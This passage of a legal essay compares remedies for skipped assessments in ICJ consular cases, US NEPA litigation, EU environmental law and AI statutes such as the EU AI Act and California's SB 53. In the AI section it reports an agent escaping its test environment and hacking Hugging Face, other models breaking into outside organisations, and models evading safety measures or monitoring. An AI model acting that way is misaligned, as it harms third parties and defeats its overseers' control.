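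Texas refused to follow the president's instruction, and in March 2008 the United States Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas*. The Court accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law, but held that the judgment was not domestic law that state courts had to apply, and that the president could not make it so on his own. Congress could have passed a law making it binding on state courts but did not.

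Mexico returned to the International Court of Justice, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others before they had received their review. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. In January 2009, in its judgment on the *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004*, the Court found that the United States had breached the July order and still owed the others a review, but it refused to order guarantees of non-repetition. The Court thus responded to the failure to carry out the missing procedure with another declaration. Texas later executed more of the 51, including Humberto Leal in 2011 and Edgar Tamayo in 2014.

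A proper review might not have saved Medellín. A Texas court had already found that he had not shown that the missing notice affected his conviction or sentence. But the court also rejected his claim for being late, and it ruled before *Avena* set out what a review had to include.

The two states were dealing with the same judgment and the same federal government, so the difference lay in what their own judges and governors were willing to do. Unlike a declaration, an order to perform a procedure needs officials inside the country who will carry it out. The United States withdrew from the protocol within a year of *Avena*, which suggests that a court that orders more than a declaration also gives governments a reason to leave its jurisdiction.

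### The Jadhav case

The International Court of Justice kept the remedy anyway in a case between India and Pakistan. In 2016 Pakistan arrested Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian national and former naval officer, and in 2017 a military court sentenced him to death for espionage and terrorism. Pakistan did not inform him of his consular rights and refused India's requests to see him. India sued and quickly obtained an interim order against his execution.

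In *Jadhav (India v. Pakistan)* (2019), the Court found the breaches by fifteen votes to one. India had asked it to annul the military court's decision and have Jadhav released. The Court refused and ordered review and reconsideration, as it had in *Avena*, but this time its order was more specific. The review had to be effective, Pakistan had to pass legislation if necessary, and the execution had to remain suspended because a stay was "an indispensable condition" of an effective review.

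That last requirement adds a standstill to the missing procedure, so the state can't make the review pointless before it ends. *Avena* had left the standstill implicit, so Mexico had to return to the Court for a separate order, which Texas ignored.

Pakistan complied in part. It allowed an Indian diplomat to meet Jadhav in September 2019, though India objected to the conditions. In May 2020 it issued an ordinance that let a foreigner in his position ask a high court to review his conviction, and parliament made this permanent in November 2021. According to Pakistan, Jadhav declined to apply. The government then asked the Islamabad High Court to appoint a lawyer for him, but India refused to take part unless it had unimpeded access to him and could choose his lawyer. By the end of 2021 Jadhav was alive, but no court had reviewed his conviction.

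A government can therefore comply on paper with much of such an order without the review ever taking place. The stay of execution has helped Jadhav more than the ordered review.

### Why Argentina and Nicaragua obtained no such order

Neither country explicitly asked for this remedy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and India asked for annulment and received a review instead.

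The consular treaty gives a court a clearer basis for ordering review than the river treaty does. It requires a state's laws to give "full effect" to the purposes of the right to consular help, and a court can read a duty to review convictions into those words. The 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay has no rule on what happens to a permit issued without consultation. But in *Avena* the Court also described review as the appropriate reparation for the breach under general principles, and in *Pulp Mills* it relied on the same idea that reparation must suit the injury, so it could have reasoned the same way about a permit.

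The Court may also have thought that it had already done the reviewing itself when it weighed the scientific evidence of harm. But it required the American courts to consider whether the missing step might have changed the outcome, which is a different question from whether the outcome was harmful.

Timing hurt both claimants. Nicaragua had the stronger case for a review, because failed talks had ended the procedure in Argentina's case but not in Nicaragua's. For the stretches of road already built, though, an order would have amounted to a study of their effects and of possible repairs. Costa Rica had already commissioned such studies, so Nicaragua lost less than Argentina did.

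The most convincing explanation for why the Court felt no need to do more for Argentina is what was at stake. In LaGrand the Court tied the remedy to prolonged detention and severe penalties, and nearly everyone it was meant to help faced execution. A mill that had not been shown to harm anyone seemed much less pressing. But that was not a good reason for doing nothing. Dismantling the mill would have been ruinous, whereas reopening the permit would have required some months of talks from Uruguay and perhaps a third stage of effluent treatment. Lowland should expressly ask for a review as an alternative to demolition, and for interim measures while Upland can still change the design.

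## American and European courts that set aside permits for missing assessments

If Upland were a federal agency in the United States, people living near its factory could ask a judge to cancel the permit until the agency finished its assessment. They would not have to prove that the factory had polluted anything. Courts in the European Union can grant a similar remedy. The American and European cases are the best evidence that a duty merely to study a project can stop it, although in several of the leading cases the project continued or later came back.

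### A law that requires only a study

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, a federal agency must find out whether a project may significantly affect the environment before it builds, funds or permits that project. If so, it must publish an environmental impact statement, which describes the likely effects and compares alternatives. An agency that is unsure can start with a shorter study and stop there if it finds no significant impact. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), agencies have historically prepared the full statement for 1 per cent or less of the actions that NEPA covers.

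NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision once it has the study. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State and expected it to reduce a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the agency did not need a finished plan to protect the deer. Under NEPA, the Service could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost, provided it had studied the consequences first.

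Unlike the treaty on the River Uruguay, which also included a duty to prevent pollution, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes only procedural duties. Any power a court has over a project under NEPA therefore comes from the remedy for skipping the required environmental study.

### Cancelling a permit and stopping a project

The Administrative Procedure Act, a general 1946 statute on challenges to federal agencies, directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Lawyers call this vacatur. A vacated permit loses its legal effect, and the agency must complete the missing step before it can issue another. An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and a court can punish disobedience. Vacatur and an injunction usually have the same practical result, because a developer without a permit cannot lawfully build.

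Vacatur, which cancels the permit, is the ordinary remedy, but judges can withhold it. The D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, weighs how serious the agency's error was against the disruption that vacatur would cause. If it decides against vacatur, it sends the study back to the agency and leaves the permit in force, which is called remand without vacatur.

An injunction is harder to get. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Navy planned sonar exercises off southern California without a full impact statement, and lower courts restricted the exercises to protect marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before the final ruling must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because the need for realistic training outweighed the risk to the animals.

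Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010) extended this caution to permanent injunctions. The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to grow a genetically modified alfalfa without first preparing an impact statement. A district judge vacated that decision and also banned nearly all new planting. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that a breach of NEPA creates no presumption in favour of an injunction and that a judge should not add one if vacatur already protects the plaintiff.

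The vacatur, which nobody had asked the Supreme Court to reverse, kept most farmers from planting the alfalfa for nearly four years. The department then finished the missing environmental impact statement and, in January 2011, again approved the crop without restrictions.

A plaintiff who cannot prove harm therefore depends heavily on vacatur, whose future is not entirely secure. In June 2025, in Trump v. CASA, the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue injunctions that block government policies for everyone. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warned that the decision may also make the legal status of vacatur "more precarious", because vacatur can likewise affect people who never sued.

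### The Dakota Access pipeline

The Dakota Access pipeline carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under the Missouri River at Lake Oahe. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation is downstream of the crossing, takes its drinking water from the river. The federal government owns the land at the crossing, so the pipeline company needed an easement, a right to run its pipe there, from the US Army Corps of Engineers. In July 2016 the Corps found that the crossing would have no significant environmental impact and decided not to prepare a full environmental impact statement. It granted the easement in February 2017, and oil began to flow in June.

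Two weeks later the district judge in the tribe's lawsuit found three errors in the Corps's study. In a second ruling that October, he still left the approval in place, because he thought the errors were not fundamental and the Corps had a good chance of justifying its finding on a second attempt (Boasberg 2017). He added that the disruption from closing the pipeline did not weigh strongly in the company's favour, but the other reasons were enough to keep the approval in place.

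In March 2020 Boasberg rejected the Corps's second attempt. He held that the Corps had still not answered serious expert criticism, including doubts about whether the company could detect a slow leak, and ordered a full impact statement. On 6 July he vacated the easement and gave the company 30 days to shut down and empty the pipeline. The appeals court suspended the shutdown order on 5 August, the day it was due to take effect.

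On 26 January 2021 the D.C. Circuit upheld the vacatur and the order for a full statement, but reversed the shutdown. Under Monsanto, a judge could not avoid the test for an injunction by calling the shutdown a consequence of vacatur. The court also noted that cancelling a construction permit naturally ends construction, whereas cancelling this easement only made the pipe's presence a trespass on federal land, "with or without oil flowing". The Corps, as manager of the land, had to decide how to respond.

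The Corps let the pipeline keep operating, and in May 2021 Boasberg refused the tribe an injunction because it had not shown that irreparable harm was likely while the Corps completed its study. The pipeline therefore operated without an easement from July 2020 until 21 May 2026, when the Corps granted a new one. CBS News' *Nearly a decade after Standing Rock protests* reports that the pipeline was then carrying roughly 540,000 barrels a day, about 4 per cent of American production.

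KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026) reports that the tribe sued again on 9 October 2026. It wants the court to overturn the new easement. Truthout's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit* says the tribe argues that the impact statement, which the Corps finished in December 2025, leaves open questions about spills and the tribe's water supply and treaty rights. The tribe also worries that the pipeline's flow could grow to 1.1 million barrels a day, the largest volume the Corps studied. An earlier suit, filed in 2024 while the Corps was still working on the statement, failed.

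The study led the Corps to attach new conditions to the easement, including better leak detection, more monitoring of groundwater and surface water, a review of the detection system by outside experts, and plans for an alternative water supply. The Corps also considered removing the crossing or moving it north, but by then the pipeline had been running for more than eight years, which probably influenced the choice.

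### The argument against building first

The most useful part of the 2021 decision for Lowland is the court's answer to the pipeline company's argument that vacatur was pointless because the Corps would probably approve the crossing again after a full study. A similar argument had succeeded at the International Court of Justice in the case about Uruguay's mill.

The D.C. Circuit held that when an agency skips a fundamental step, a court should ask whether the agency can justify skipping it, not whether it can justify the project. Otherwise an agency that felt confident about the eventual result would have little reason to finish its study before building.

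The court also drew on an earlier ruling about a uranium mine. Without the impact statement, there may be little information about the harm a project could do or how to reduce it, so a judge should doubt that the agency chose correctly. The missing evidence then counts against the party that failed to collect it, rather than against the neighbour, as it did in Pulp Mills and the road case.

### What Seven County changed

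Four years later the Supreme Court took a different view of how much a defective study should matter. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. The statement did not examine in detail the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. In August 2023 the appeals court in Washington vacated the approval, mainly for that reason.

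In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, decided on 29 May 2025, all eight participating justices voted to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that five of them went further than the case required. They held that an agency need not study separate projects, even foreseeable ones that would not happen without the project before it. They also held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on how broad, long and detailed a study should be, as long as the choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three justices would have held only that the Surface Transportation Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of the oil it carried, so it did not need to study the oil's effects.

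On remedies, the majority said that even if a statement falls short in some respects, a court need not vacate the approval "absent reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" after adding more to the study. This is close to the question the D.C. Circuit had refused to ask about Dakota Access, and it brings American law nearer to the reasoning in Pulp Mills. A plaintiff who proves a gap in the study may now also have to suggest that filling it could change the agency's decision.

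The scope of this passage is unclear. The Court had already found the railway's statement adequate and did not need to discuss remedies, so the passage is not binding, as *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from the Washington think tank IFP, notes. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests it could mean either that some errors are harmless or that judges may leave a permit in force while the agency corrects the study. More projects will go ahead on either reading. But the passage concerns a statement with gaps, so an agency that prepared no statement at all, like the Corps for Dakota Access, has a weaker case for relying on it.

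Early cases suggest that lower courts are following the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of later decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80 per cent of them. Where agencies lost, judges often left the permit in force if the error was isolated and cancelling the permit would cause severe disruption. Courts still use vacatur, though. A federal court in Washington State set aside a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on.

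WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, also tells clients that starting construction can strengthen their case against vacatur. The advice is legally sound, and it illustrates what worried the judges in the Dakota Access case.

### Suspending consent under European law

A European Union directive has required an assessment of major projects since 1985. Like NEPA, it does not prohibit harmful projects. National courts apply the directive, and the European Court of Justice answers their questions about what it means.

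The leading case on remedies, Wells (C-201/02), concerned an English quarry that had a permission from 1947 but had been inactive for many years. To reopen, it needed new working conditions, which the government approved in the 1990s without an assessment. Delena Wells, who lived beside the quarry, objected. In 2004 the Court held that the approval needed an assessment and that she could rely on the directive against the government. National authorities had to undo the unlawful consequences of the omission by any means within their powers, for example by suspending or revoking the consent so that an assessment could be done.

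In Wells, the Court left the details of the remedy to national law, provided that the remedy was no weaker than the one for a similar breach of domestic law and was not practically impossible to obtain. It did not order anyone to close the quarry. National courts therefore still differ in how readily they cancel a permit.

Courts differ on whether they may uphold a permit because the missing step would have changed nothing. In Altrip (C-72/12), a German case about a flood basin on the Rhine, the European Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that national law could allow this for some procedural defects. But the national court must not put any of the burden of proof on the complainant. It must be satisfied that the defect made no difference, based on evidence from the developer and the authority and the rest of the file. Argentina would have had a much better chance under this rule, since Uruguay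 could not simply have relied on the lack of proof that consultation would have led to another site.

The Doel case (C-411/17) dealt with a project that a country might be unable to stop. In 2015 the Belgian parliament extended the lives of two nuclear reactors near Antwerp by ten years, which involved about €700 million of upgrading, without an assessment. In 2019 the European Court held that Belgium should have made one first, including the possible effects in the Netherlands. It then set out when the reactors could keep running:

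- Belgium could make the assessment late if national law allowed it, but not in a way that let the state evade the rule. The assessment had to cover the effects since the extension as well as those still to come.
- A national court could keep the extension in force in the meantime only if closing the reactors posed a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that nothing else could avert.
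- The extension could stay in force only for as long as was strictly necessary to put the breach right.

The exception is narrower than the American one, because an American judge can weigh any kind of disruption, including a company's losses. Even so, Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2020 but left its effects in place until the end of 2022 at the latest. Belgium carried out the assessment, parliament confirmed the extension, and both reactors ran until 2025, as the government had originally planned.

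### The wind farm at Derrybrien

A missing assessment did end one large project in Ireland, after it had been operating for years. Developers started building a wind farm at Derrybrien, in County Galway, in 2003 without a proper assessment, and the work caused a huge peat landslide that October. The European Court found in 2008 that Ireland had broken the directive. Ireland still did not have the site assessed, and the wind farm kept operating. In 2019 the Court fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 a day until it complied. The fines totalled about €17 million.

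The owner, a state-controlled electricity company, finally applied for retrospective permission. Ireland's planning board refused it in February 2022, and the company announced that it would decommission all 70 turbines. Argentina had wanted the same outcome for Uruguay's mill.

Derrybrien involved more than a procedural breach, because the landslide had caused serious harm and the planning board made a substantive decision when it refused permission. But the European Court fined Ireland for the missing assessment rather than the landslide, and without the fines the board might never have had to decide.

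### Compensation is a separate matter

European courts are much more willing to suspend a permit than to award money. Jutta Leth owned a house near Vienna airport. Austria had approved extensions to the airport without an assessment, and she claimed €120,000 because aircraft noise had reduced the value of her house. In Leth (C-420/11), the European Court held in 2013 that the directive protects people against this kind of loss, but that a missing assessment does not by itself entitle them to compensation. Leth had to show that the breach had directly caused her loss, which would be difficult because Austria could have assessed the noise and approved the extensions anyway.

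Upland's lawyers could make the same argument against Lowland, and the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Serbia in 2007. Suspending a permit avoids the problem because a court can require the missing assessment without knowing what it would have changed. American plaintiffs cannot recover damages under NEPA, so vacatur is more important to them.

### How often the lawsuits succeed

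Plaintiffs challenge only a small fraction of federal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) puts the average at 100 to 150 cases a year, against more than 100,000 actions that NEPA covers. The great majority of those actions are routine, so the overall rate understates how often the projects people care about are litigated.

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, followed 355 major energy and transport projects for which agencies completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of them in court before they were built, nearly always with a claim under NEPA. They challenged about half of the pipelines and almost two-thirds of the solar farms.

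Most plaintiffs lose. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeal cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 per cent. WilmerHale found a similar share after Seven County, but this does not show that the ruling made no difference. The samples are not really comparable, because the Breakthrough Institute's covers only appeals and WilmerHale's covers only cases in which judges applied the new ruling.

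The Breakthrough Institute also found that an average of 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the appeal. Many developers can build while a case is pending, as the Dakota Access company did, so this figure does not measure delay. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* puts the typical delay after a court cancels a permit at three years, including further litigation. Its authors represent the mining industry and have an interest in a high figure, but three years is plausible, and the delay for the alfalfa was longer.

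There is less evidence on whether winning in court changes the project. *To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) traced what happened after federal appeals courts sent decisions back to agencies. The challengers obtained major changes in about 40 per cent of cases. The study is old and mostly covers other statutes, so it is only a rough guide.

A count of lawsuits also leaves out the projects that agencies improved because they expected to be sued. The Supreme Court's main complaint in Seven County, as the law firm Hogan Lovells quotes it, was that strict judges had made agencies "take ever more time" and write ever longer statements. If this is right, the threat of vacatur affects far more decisions than the few that courts cancel, though longer statements are not necessarily better.

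### Delay for good and bad projects

Critics object that vacatur does not depend on a project's merits. A judge who finds a gap in a study can hold up a solar farm as easily as an oil pipeline, and the figures on solar litigation suggest that this is a real problem. Derrybrien's turbines also produced clean electricity. Opponents may also care less about the study than about delaying the project and raising its cost until the developer gives up.

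Lawsuits sometimes delay a project until someone with the power to refuse it does so. In November 2018 a judge in Montana blocked the Keystone XL oil pipeline because parts of the government's study were out of date. President Trump issued a new permit a few months later, but other lawsuits slowed the work, and President Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office in January 2021. The lawsuits helped keep Keystone XL unfinished until a president who opposed it took office, but they did not defeat it by themselves. The next project stopped this way may well be one that the other side of politics supports.

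The SPEED Act, a bill in Congress, would abolish the remedy. Judges could only send a study back, with 180 days to correct it. IFP, which wants reform, concedes that this would give agencies less reason to comply and leave courts unable to hold them to account even in extreme cases. IFP's second option would make remand without vacatur the default. This seems better, particularly if judges reserved vacatur for agencies that did no study at all.

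Defenders of the present law can also reply that a developer usually avoids the worst delays by waiting for the study to be finished before spending money on construction. This is only partly fair, because the agency is responsible for the study and the developer can't control its mistakes. Their better argument is that shortcuts may not save time. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, expect agencies that cut back their studies and public consultation to face more lawsuits and other opposition, and say they may finish later than before.

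The objection still has force, because halting a project is a crude way to protect the environment and the court cannot know in advance whether the study will find anything. But the studies exist because nobody knows this until they are done. A rule that delayed only bad projects would need a substantive test to identify them, and Congress deliberately left that out of NEPA.

### What the International Court lacks

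These courts do not need the defendant's agreement for each case, because Congress has consented in advance to lawsuits against federal agencies, and a country that joins the European Union accepts the European Court's authority. The International Court of Justice has jurisdiction over Upland only if Upland consents.

Private people can also start a case. Wells needed only to live beside the quarry, whereas Lowland's residents would have to persuade their government to sue. An American plaintiff must show that the project threatens some concrete interest but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, need only show that the agency could conceivably change its position after a proper study, not that it would. Because of Seven County, whether the agency would change its position may now matter more when the judge chooses a remedy, but plaintiffs can still sue without proving it.

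An American or European judge can then cancel the permit. The developer, its lenders and its insurers all depend on it, so cancelling it can stop construction without police intervention. The International Court of Justice cannot cancel a permit under Upland's law. At most it can order Upland to revoke the permit, and Upland's own officials would have to do so.

A government normally carries out the orders of American and European courts, or, in Ireland's case, a European institution could keep demanding money until the government obeyed. The International Court of Justice cannot fine a state, and when Texas ignored its order to spare Medellín, the court could only find another breach. The Dakota Access case shows that this difference can be overstated. The appeals court had jurisdiction, the easement had been cancelled, and the ruling bound the federal agency. But the agency, which had skipped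 the study, also controlled the land, and it chose to leave the pipeline running.

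## AI laws that penalise missing assessments and disclosures

Companies need no permit to train or release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union or the United States, so a judge has no permit to cancel, unlike the easement that the Dakota Access company needed to cross federal land. Legislatures have mostly relied on fines instead, and the EU has added a power to take a model off its market. Regulators can enforce these laws without proving that a skipped step hurt anyone, so in that respect the laws are stronger than the rules that Argentina and Nicaragua relied on. But the American fines are far smaller than the cost of delaying a model.

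### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models.

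Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

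Most of these duties are procedural. The duty to mitigate risk is substantive, but the Act does not define how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Each company that signs it sets its own acceptable level of risk and promises to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission.

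The European Commission can fine a provider for omitting a required assessment or disclosure even if no harm results, but it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a harmless omission would probably attract much less than the maximum. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

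The same article allows fines for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. An AI company that withholds its risk assessment from the Commission therefore commits a second breach. This removes the advantage Uruguay had in *Pulp Mills*, where telling a neighbouring state less made it harder for that state to prove harm.

### Taking a model off the market

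Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", a power that resembles the cancellation of a permit. A provider that refuses faces another fine of up to 3 per cent.

It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power just because a risk assessment is missing. Article 93 gives it three options:

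- It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. (Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.) It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk.
- It can require a provider to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- It can ask for the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall. The text sets no further condition for this.

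The omission of Article 55 is odd because it leaves the Commission without an express power to order the missing assessment. The Commission can achieve most of the same effect through Article 91, which lets it demand the documents that Article 55 requires. A company that never wrote them would have to admit it or risk a fine for misleading the regulator.

The third option is broad enough to cover a model that nobody has properly assessed. The company would reply that a recall is not "appropriate" unless the model is dangerous, which is close to the argument that kept Uruguay's mill open. The Commission would have a better answer than Argentina did, because suspending an online service is much cheaper than dismantling a factory, and the company can restore it within hours once the assessment is finished. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a recall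 achieves much less because other people already have copies.

A recall would also apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its own offices.

The AI Act is stricter about some other products. A company may not sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, until it has completed a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. This is a true standstill, although the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for most such systems. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, including, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. EU legislators chose not to apply either measure to the most powerful general-purpose models.

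### Training and testing

The AI Act does not forbid any training run. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This procedural duty can apply before the model is finished, but providers do not have to wait for an answer.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption became important in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers argue the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

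Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a middle position from a Commission official. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading would let the Commission act on the worst incidents, but it has the same weakness that Judge Dugard saw in the Court's treatment of Nicaragua's dredging. A developer that carelessly tested a dangerous model would fall under the Act only if it was unlucky and an incident followed. Kierans and colleagues point out that a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, including the ability to evade safety measures. If so, a duty that begins when the model goes on sale begins too late. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's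 development as well as its use, so at least a provider that later sells the model should have to account for how it was built.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to issue a transparency report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

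Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, lists the breaches that lead to a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can seek it, and does not have to prove harm for any of these breaches.

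California's SB 53 also penalises a developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which turns the company's promises into legal duties. If the framework says the developer will not release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the safeguards, releasing the model without those tests breaks the law. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but SB 53 does not give it the power to withdraw the model. The developer can avoid a breach by changing its framework before the release, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

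In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes other provisions of the bill that did not become law, including annual audits by independent assessors and penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53, which he signed a year later.

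New York dropped a similar ban from its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban and closely follows SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

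Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, reviving an idea that California dropped. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it reports, which a reader of its public report cannot do.

Legislators in California and New York voted for a substantive limit on releasing dangerous models, but both governors refused to accept it. Developers would have had to guess what a court might think after a disaster, because there is no agreed way to tell when the risk from a model becomes unreasonable. But companies face the same uncertainty in other areas of law, where courts decide after an accident whether their precautions were reasonable.

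### What a skipped assessment would cost

Suppose a developer had $40 billion in worldwide revenue last year and expects its new model to bring in an extra $4 billion a year. The model is ready, but a proper risk assessment would take another month and cost about $333 million in delayed or lost sales. The company releases the model without the assessment, and no harm follows.

| Law | Highest penalty for one breach | Penalty as a share of the cost of a month's delay |
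|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 360% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.3% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.3% |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.9% |

The company earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. If it cared only about money, it would do better to pay SB 53's maximum penalty than to delay this model by even three hours. Even if customers waited and the company lost only a tenth of the delayed sales, the delay would cost 33 times as much as the penalty. The state could count several violations, such as failing to publish a report and breaking the company's own framework, but it would need hundreds to make the penalties exceed the cost of the delay.

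The maximum EU fine is large enough to deter the company if it thinks its chance of receiving that fine is more than about 28 per cent, because the expected fine then exceeds the cost of the delay. But the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, and it would probably not impose the maximum for a first breach that harmed nobody. A fine of $120 million, a tenth of the maximum, would be less than the cost of the delay, so the company would save money by skipping the assessment even if it were certain to be caught.

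SB 1047's penalties would have come closer to the cost of delay. If the computing power for this model cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. However, the bill reserved these penalties for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped a required step without either result would not have faced them.

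These sums overstate the temptation to break the law. Most large companies do not treat fines as just another business expense, and a developer publicly found to have lied about safety could lose customers and staff. An assessment can also run alongside the last weeks of training, so it need not delay the release by a full month. The $1 million penalty is probably enough to make a company write a report, since reports are cheap, but it gives the company little reason to hold back a finished model because of the report's findings.

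### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. That year was a rough test of what a disclosure duty achieves without a penalty. Most leading developers signed the code of practice and held regular talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, but many smaller ones did little. In late August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, including one set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these companies may have had an excuse, because the Act gives models already on the market in August 2025 an extra two years to comply.

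These requests are a good example of action on a purely procedural breach, since nobody had to show that a missing summary had harmed a copyright holder. Boursorama's *l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes them as a stage before any formal investigation.

The other requests concerned safety and went to some of the most advanced developers, whom the Commission did not name. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests.

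In late November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. The newsletter reports that, in an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

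The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which contains the detailed rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, entered into force only on 10 August 2026, so a fine by December would have been surprisingly quick.

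Staffing is a more serious problem. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The staff have to examine companies that each employ thousands of people and know their own models far better than any regulator could.

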